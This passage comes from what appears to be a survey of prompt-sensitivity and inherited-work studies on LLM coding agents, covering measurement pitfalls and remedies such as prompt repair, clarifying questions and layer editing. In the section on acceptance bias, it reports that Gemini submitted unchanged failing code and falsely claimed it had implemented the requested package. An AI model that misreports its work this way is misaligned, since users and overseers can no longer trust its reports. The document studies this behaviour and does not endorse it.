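| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |

The drops range from 20.6 to 53.5 points, far more than any rewrite of working code caused. The Terminal-Bench figures are less precise because they cover only 21 tasks, so each task accounts for almost five points. On DeepSWE, GLM beat Qwen by 17.8 points when both started clean, but lost by 15.2 points when both started from inherited work.

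In most cases little work remained, since the median DeepSWE state already passed 98.4% of the tests. The agents were also capable of finishing it. From a clean start, they passed 73% to 88% of the tests that the inherited code failed. Yet when they started from the inherited code, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning in 59% to 88% of their failed runs.

Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. The agents looked at the inherited changes in every run, but they tended to treat those changes as defining the task instead of checking them against the request. In one case, the inherited code failed 11 tests that Gemini passed from a clean start. Given the inherited code, Gemini ran the project's visible tests, which passed, and submitted after 43 steps without changing a file. It reported in its closing message that it had implemented the requested package. GPT-6-Sol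 more often identified the defect and tried to repair it, but many of its repairs failed.

Accepting earlier work is sometimes reasonable. If a request has two plausible meanings, existing code is evidence for one of them, and the *TestJack* audit found that some of DeepSWE's prompts are underspecified. Two reviewers had excluded attempts where the request and the tests disagreed, so ambiguity probably accounts for only part of the drop. Ambiguity also doesn't explain the unfinished files well. When the reference solution changed a file that the first agent hadn't touched, the second agent changed such a file in at most 15% of runs, compared with at least 40% from a clean start.

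Some agents in the rewritten repositories threw out correct code that looked strange. In the DeepSWE runs, by contrast, the inherited work looked normal but was wrong, and no run discarded all of it.

### When the scaffold changes

The scaffold itself can change during an experiment, because many coding agents update automatically. Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured the effect by running one self-hosted model, Qwen3-Next-80B, with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code. They tested each release twice on the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

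The resolve rate varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend over time. Some of that range is noise, because two runs of the same task with the same release had different outcomes 12.3% of the time. That implies an average variance of about 0.06 per run and a standard error of about 2.5 points for a release's 100 runs. Thirty-five identical releases would then typically span about 10 points. The measured span was 16 points, so the updates probably did affect the resolve rate, but by less than the gap between the best and worst scores.

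The effect on token use was clearer. The first nine releases used an average of 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest ones used 668,000. Release 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and also solved 26% of tasks, but it used 52% more tokens. It had new versions of the search tools and a new way of presenting tool output to the model. The ten-minute limit per task may have hidden some benefits of the later releases, which took more turns and so could have run out of time more often.

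### What a tester must hold fixed

An update to the scaffold can change the cost, and perhaps the resolve rate, by more than all the rewrites Mahmud and colleagues tried. OpenCode averaged 18 releases a week during the period Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied, so a two-week experiment could span dozens of them. The tester should turn off automatic updates and record the exact versions of the model and the scaffold, along with the system prompt, the tools and the sampling settings. Alternating between original and altered tasks, instead of running all the originals first, protects against changes the tester doesn't know about, such as an unannounced update to a commercial model.

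The limits on steps, time and money also have to be the same in every condition. If rewritten files are longer, more runs can fail under a tight limit because the agent has more to read. It helps to report how many runs hit a limit under each condition.

A test should change either the wording of the issue or the code in the repository, but not both at once. The agent must still have access to any names that the hidden tests import, as it did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

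The tester should run the project's tests on a rewritten repository before giving it to an agent. Chen and colleagues kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. They had to check that the bug tests still failed because a rewrite can accidentally fix the bug. The tester should also keep the hidden tests outside the repository, where neither the rewrite nor the agent can alter them.

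If the rewrite is a separate commit, an agent can find it in the version history and undo it, so the tester should include the rewritten code in the starting commit and remove the original from the history. In a test of inherited work, though, visible uncommitted changes are realistic. Li and colleagues left them in place and allowed agents to discard them.

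## Making generated code less sensitive to the prompt

### Repairing the description

Of the remedies for a mistyped prompt, having a language model correct the text before it writes the program takes the least computation. Rabbi and colleagues tried this with Magicoder on the ten kinds of description change in their study. They took the altered description out of each prompt and instructed Magicoder to fix spelling, grammar and typos without deleting information or adding code. They then put the corrected text back and had Magicoder write the program. The correction adds one short model call per prompt.

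These are the shares of tasks that Magicoder solved on all five variants, averaged over the ten changes:

| Language | Original prompt | Altered prompt | Repaired prompt | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 63% | 41.9% | 43.5% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| C++ | 55% | 37.2% | 39.3% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| JavaScript | 51% | 29.8% | 36.9% | 11.7% | 4.6% |

(The repaired scores are the altered ones plus the gains and minus the losses. The paper labels its repair results pass@5, but they match its worst-case scores, which require five correct programs out of five.)

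Repairing the prompt closed about a third of the gap in JavaScript and roughly a tenth in Java and C++. Repair cannot close the part of the gap that comes from requiring five successes instead of one. It worked best on stray spaces and damaged letters. It did little for synonyms and for descriptions translated into another language and back, because that text is already grammatical and the model has nothing to correct.

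Trying repeatedly to repair a prompt can make the generated code less accurate. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, tested self-denoising, in which a model tries several times in a row to recover the clean prompt. On prompts whose perturbations had already reduced accuracy substantially, self-denoising lowered pass@1 further in six of eight settings. With typos and missing letters, Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) fell from 30.0% to 1.4% on HumanEval but rose from 19.0% to 44.4% on MBPP. The researchers suggest that HumanEval's prompts are more likely to change meaning during repair because they are longer. A safer design repairs only the prose, leaves names, numbers and examples unchanged, and keeps the original prompt so that the user can compare the two versions.

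Models can also try to restore information missing from the prompt. In *Prompt robustness in code generation*, Yu (2026) used a small agent to put back omitted context and add hints about libraries. The pass@1 of CodeT5+, an old model, rose from 25.5–26.0% to 27.0% on 200 MBPP tasks, a gain of only two or three tasks.

### Putting formulas in a standard form

A formula, unlike a sentence, can be rewritten in ways that are provably equivalent. Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026) used this property in *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation* to test models on prompts that differ only in the form of a formula.

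One task is to find all numbers with $b$ digits that are also the $b$-th power of a natural number $a$. With the condition $x = a^b$, GPT-4o wrote a program that computed the power. The researchers then added $b$ to both sides:

$$x + b = a^b + b$$

GPT-4o's new program set $x$ to $a^b + b$. For $a=4$ and $b=2$, it would compute 18 instead of 16.

Sarker and colleagues score a model by the share of equivalent formulas for which its program behaves like a trusted reference program. To improve this score, they simplify each formula before the model sees it, for example by subtracting a $b$ that had been added to both sides. This raised the score from 54.05% to 74.42%, removing about 44% of the failures. Models were less robust when they had to do mathematics with the formula than when they only had to translate it into code. For example, computing the force between two bodies only requires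 translating the formula, whereas computing the work needed to move one of them requires an integral.

Software that produces specifications might write $x + b = a^b + b$, though few people would write it by hand. The simplifier also has to follow the rules of the programming language. In C, `(n / 2) * 2` gives 6 when `n` is 7, because integer division discards the remainder. A simplifier that used ordinary algebra would reduce the expression to `n` and change the task.

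### Asking the user

If the user left out a requirement, a model can only guess it or ask. ClarifyGPT decides whether a description is unclear by generating several programs from it and checking whether they behave alike (*A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*, 2025). If they don't, it asks the user questions and uses the answers to write the final program. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this raised GPT-4's score on the hand-checked part of MBPP from 70.96% to 80.80%.

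The check requires generating several extra programs per request, and it fails when every program is based on the same wrong assumption, as often happened in the experiment by Richter and Papadakis.

HumanEvalComm was an early benchmark of whether models ask about faulty requirements, but it doesn't label exactly what is unclear in each task. Fang and colleagues added such labels in ClarifyCodeBench. In each of up to six rounds, a model must either ask one question or submit its program. GPT-4o judges whether a question concerns a detail that was deleted from the task. If so, the model receives the missing information. Otherwise, it receives a reply that nothing is ambiguous on that point.

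To score the questions, let $K$ be the number of missing details and $n$ the number of questions the model asks. Let $h_i$ be 1 if question $i$ concerns a detail that the model hasn't yet asked about, and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

The tasks have 1.65 missing details on average. If two details are missing, a model that asks an irrelevant question and then a useful one scores $0.63/1.63 = 0.39$, while a model that asks one useful question and then writes the program scores 1, even though it never asked about the other detail. The score therefore needs to be read alongside the number of questions.

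| Model | Questions per task | Question score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 |

Most models asked too few questions. When two details were missing, even the best model asked about both in only 8% of tasks. Models were fairly good at asking about units and numerical precision but rarely asked how to break ties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions when allowed to reason first, and its pass@1 on the incomplete tasks fell from 38.2% to 34.3%. When Fang and colleagues gave the models all the right questions and answers, the models did almost as well as with the complete description, which suggests that their main weakness is in asking the questions rather than using the answers.

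Gemini had the opposite problem: it asked more questions than necessary, and many of them weren't about what was unclear. ClarifyCodeBench includes only unclear tasks, so it can't measure how often a model would interrupt a user needlessly, but the false alarms described earlier allow a rough estimate. If 10 of a user's 100 requests were unclear, a tool that flagged descriptions as readily as Claude 3.5 did would interrupt the user about 94 times, and about 85 of those interruptions would be needless.

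*Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses a separate classifier intended to let clear requests skip the question step. How cautious such a classifier should be depends on the consequences of an error. If answering a question takes one minute and fixing a wrong program takes 20, asking saves time on average when it prevents a wrong program more than one time in 20.

### Reasoning before writing code

Chain-of-thought prompting instructs a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* tests whether this makes code generation more robust. Models either wrote only the program or first wrote a plan in pseudocode. The tasks were 210 hard Python problems from the MHPP collection and 298 from BigCodeBench.

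The plan helped some models and hurt others on unaltered prompts. At a temperature of 0.5, it raised DeepSeek-Coder (6.7B) from 7.4% to 10.4% on BigCodeBench but lowered it from 25.2% to 21.4% on MHPP. CodeLlama (13B) also fell on MHPP, from 17.1% to 8.1%, as did GPT-5-mini, from 55.2% to 49.0%. The overall difference was not significant in a paired test ($p=0.705$).

The researchers then applied seven changes to the descriptions and tested DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder (7B). The table gives the average size of the change in score, relative to the original score:

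| Change to the description | Program only | Plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Swapped letters | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Replaced letters | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Changed inflections | 10.1% | 22.1% |
| Inserted synonyms | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Replaced synonyms | 16.3% | 8.0% |
| Translation and back | 10.3% | 6.4% |

(The paper prints 8028 for replaced synonyms with a plan. Its rank in the paper implies about 8.0.)

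The average is about 13% in both columns. Planning seems to help with rewording and to hurt when words are damaged, perhaps because the model repeats the damage in its plan. But these figures ignore the direction of each change, so an edit that raised the score counts as a degradation. Some are also based on few successes, such as DeepSeek's 7.4% on BigCodeBench, which represents only 22 solved tasks. Gaining or losing two of them is a relative change of 9%.

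A plan can change the program without making it correct. In the paper's example, stray capital letters in a scheduling task led Qwen to simulate a clock instead of using a priority queue. Both programs look wrong as printed. The first doesn't account for when tasks start, and the second never stops because it doesn't remove finished tasks from its list.

A simpler change to the prompt may help more. In one added sentence, the researchers warned the model that the description might contain typos or paraphrases and told it to infer the intended behaviour. They report that this made both conditions more stable. When Qwen worked without a plan, the warning also raised its score on unaltered MHPP prompts from 26.2% to 32.4%, so the benefit can't come only from coping with typos.

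These results provide little evidence about current models trained to reason before they answer. GPT-5-mini already reasons first, and requiring a plan may just get in the way. The study didn't test GPT-5-mini on altered prompts.

### Choosing among several programs

Generating several programs helps if the user can find a correct one among them. At a temperature of 1.0 and with a plan, Qwen solved 25.2% of MHPP with a single program and 44.3% with at least one of ten. Always choosing a correct program when there is one would add 19 percentage points, but it would require generating ten times as many programs.

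Without reliable tests, a common way to choose among generated programs is by agreement. The user runs all the programs on the same inputs, groups those that give the same outputs, and picks one from the largest group. This works well if correct programs agree and wrong ones fail in different ways. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and writes five programs. If every wrong program gives different outputs, the correct programs form the largest group when there are at least two of them, which happens 66% of the time. If all wrong programs make the same mistake, at least three must be correct, which happens only 32% of the time, so choosing by agreement is worse than taking the first program, which is right 40% of the time.

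A misread or incomplete prompt tends to produce shared mistakes. In the palindrome task from ClarifyCodeBench, where the answer has to begin with the given string, the faulty program appended the whole string in reverse. Suppose three of five programs do this and two are correct:

| Input | Two correct programs | Three wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| `ABC` | `ABCBA` | `ABCCBA` |
| `ABB` | `ABBA` | `ABBBBA` |
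| `A` | `A` | `AA` |

The incorrect programs are the majority on every input, so testing more inputs would only make their agreement look more convincing. Generating 50 programs instead of five wouldn't help either if 60% of them still made this mistake.

A check based on the task itself works better. A single letter is already a palindrome, so `AA` can't be the shortest answer for `A`. One such test rejects all three wrong programs. The examples in a prompt can also serve as tests, which is one reason detailed prompts are useful.

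A user can generate several programs from different paraphrases of the same prompt. The programs are then less likely to share an error caused by one phrase. This won't help when the prompt omits a requirement, because every paraphrase omits it too.

### Feeding test failures back

Tests can also guide a correction. A program runs the tests, adds any failure to the prompt and has the model try again. For example, Liu, Yang and colleagues describe a task to compute $2^n$ modulo $p$. CodeLlama (7B) solved it with the original prompt, but when the description contained "mmodulo" and "numerixs", it wrote

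```python
return (n * 2) % p
```

In the prompt's first example, `modp(3, 5)` is 3, but this program returns 1. A message with the input and both results would give the model evidence that the program is wrong and a case to work through. Each round requires another generation and another test run, which can take minutes in a large project.

The loop works only if the expected results are right. If the model that misunderstood the palindrome task also writes the tests, it may produce this one:

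```python
assert shortest_palindrome("ABC") == "ABCCBA"
```

If the tests and the program are based on the same misreading of the prompt, the wrong program passes. A correct program would fail, and a loop that revises code until it passes the tests would then push the model to replace it with a wrong one. Suppose that 15 of 100 programs contain slips and another 15 follow a misreading. Tests based on that misreading could at best catch the 15 slips. Once the model fixed those, all 100 programs would pass, but 15 would still be wrong.

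The expected results therefore have to come from a source other than the model's reading of the prompt, such as the user's examples or the project's existing tests. The model can also propose tests for the user to approve. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* describes TiCoder, which uses generated tests to help users clarify what they want. Most people can say at once whether `ABC` should become `ABCCBA`, even if they wouldn't have thought to mention it in the prompt.

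### Training on altered prompts

Someone with access to a model's weights can train it on the kinds of prompt that cause trouble. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* does this with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and about 30,000 programming instructions from the training data of SafeCoder, one of the security methods discussed earlier. The researchers fine-tuned each model once on the clean instructions and again on versions with typos, synonyms and rephrased sentences. The average HumanEval scores were:

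| Model | Clean prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Fine-tuned on clean instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Fine-tuned on altered instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from fine-tuning on instructions, whether or not they are altered. Altering the training instructions raises scores on altered prompts by only 0.5 points and lowers scores on clean prompts by 1.0. By these averages, altered training data improves the overall score only if more than about two thirds of the prompts a model receives are altered.

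The effect of altering the data varies by model. For one of two versions of CodeLlama (7B), it raised the score on altered prompts from 25.4% to 29.3% but lowered the score on clean prompts from 35.4% to 33.0%. DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B), the strongest model in the study, lost accuracy on both kinds of prompt.

The low scores before fine-tuning are also suspicious. CodeLlama fell from 28.7% to 3.2%, whereas similar models in the NLPerturbator study lost only a few per cent of their scores on average when the prompts changed. The altered prompts here were probably much more damaged than NLPerturbator's, or had some other fault that ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to handle.

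In the study, training on typos or on a mixture of changes improved robustness most. Training on rephrased sentences had no significant effect ($p=0.46$). Altering 50% to 70% of the instructions in the data gave the best balance.

### Editing a single layer

CREME, the method that Liu, Yang and colleagues propose, needs only one original prompt and one damaged version of it. It looks for the layer of the model where the damage matters most. For each layer $\ell$, it runs the damaged prompt but replaces that layer's hidden states with those from the original prompt. The rest of the model then continues as usual, and tests check the resulting programs. If $A$ is the pass rate, the share of the loss that this restores is

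$$\frac{A_\ell - A_{\text{damaged}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{damaged}}}$$

If the pass rate is 0.8 with the original prompt, 0.2 with the damaged one and 0.65 after the replacement, layer $\ell$ restores 75% of the loss. CREME picks the layer with the highest value and adjusts one of its weight matrices in up to 20 steps. With $h$ for the layer's hidden states before the edit and $h'$ for those during it, the adjustment minimises

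$$\text{MSE}(h'_{\text{damaged}}, h_{\text{original}}) + 0.1\,\text{MSE}(h'_{\text{original}}, h_{\text{original}})$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference. The first term makes the damaged prompt look like the original one to the later layers. The second keeps the original prompt's hidden states close to what they were.

The researchers tested CREME on CodeLlama (7B) and Qwen2.5-Coder (7B). They used one prompt for the edit and tested the edited model on other prompts with the same kind of damage. Averaged over eight settings, pass@1 was 69% with the original prompts and 23% with the damaged ones, rising to 37% with the damaged ones after the edit. The 63% gain reported in the paper is relative to the scores on damaged prompts before the edit. Scores on clean prompts changed by less than one percentage point.

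Some of the gain is probably due to chance, because the researchers kept only prompts with large measured losses. Comparing CREME with another method on the same prompts is more informative. LoRA, which trains small added matrices to bring the two sets of hidden states together, reached 34%, about three points less than CREME.

CREME was weakest on rephrased sentences, where it recovered 16% of the loss, compared with an average of 30% across 20 kinds of change. Each of its edits also targets one kind of change, while real prompts can contain several.

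### Matching the remedy to the failure

In this table, "small" means at most 7 billion parameters, and "old" means released before 2025.

| Cause of failure | Remedy | Measured effect | Models behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and stray spaces | Repair the description | 1.6 to 7.1 points more tasks solved on every variant, averaged over all ten changes | Small and old only |
| Typos, with access to the weights | Fine-tune on instructions | 6.2% to 26.3% on altered prompts; altering the training data adds 0.5 points | Small and old only |
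| One known kind of damage, with access to the weights | Edit one layer with CREME | 23% to 37% on prompts chosen for their large losses | Small and old only |
| Synonyms and paraphrases | Plan before writing code | Smaller changes in score, but larger ones for damaged words | Small and old only |
| Formula in an unusual form | Simplify the formula | 54.05% to 74.42% of equivalent formulas handled correctly | Include GPT-4o, which is old |
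| Missing requirement | Ask the user | 70.96% to 80.80% with ClarifyGPT | Old only; newer models often fail to ask |
| Mistakes that vary between runs | Generate several programs and choose with tests | At most 25.2% to 44.3% with ten programs | Small and old only |
| The same misreading in every run | Use examples or tests that the user has approved | Depends on whether a test covers the misreading | Worked example only |
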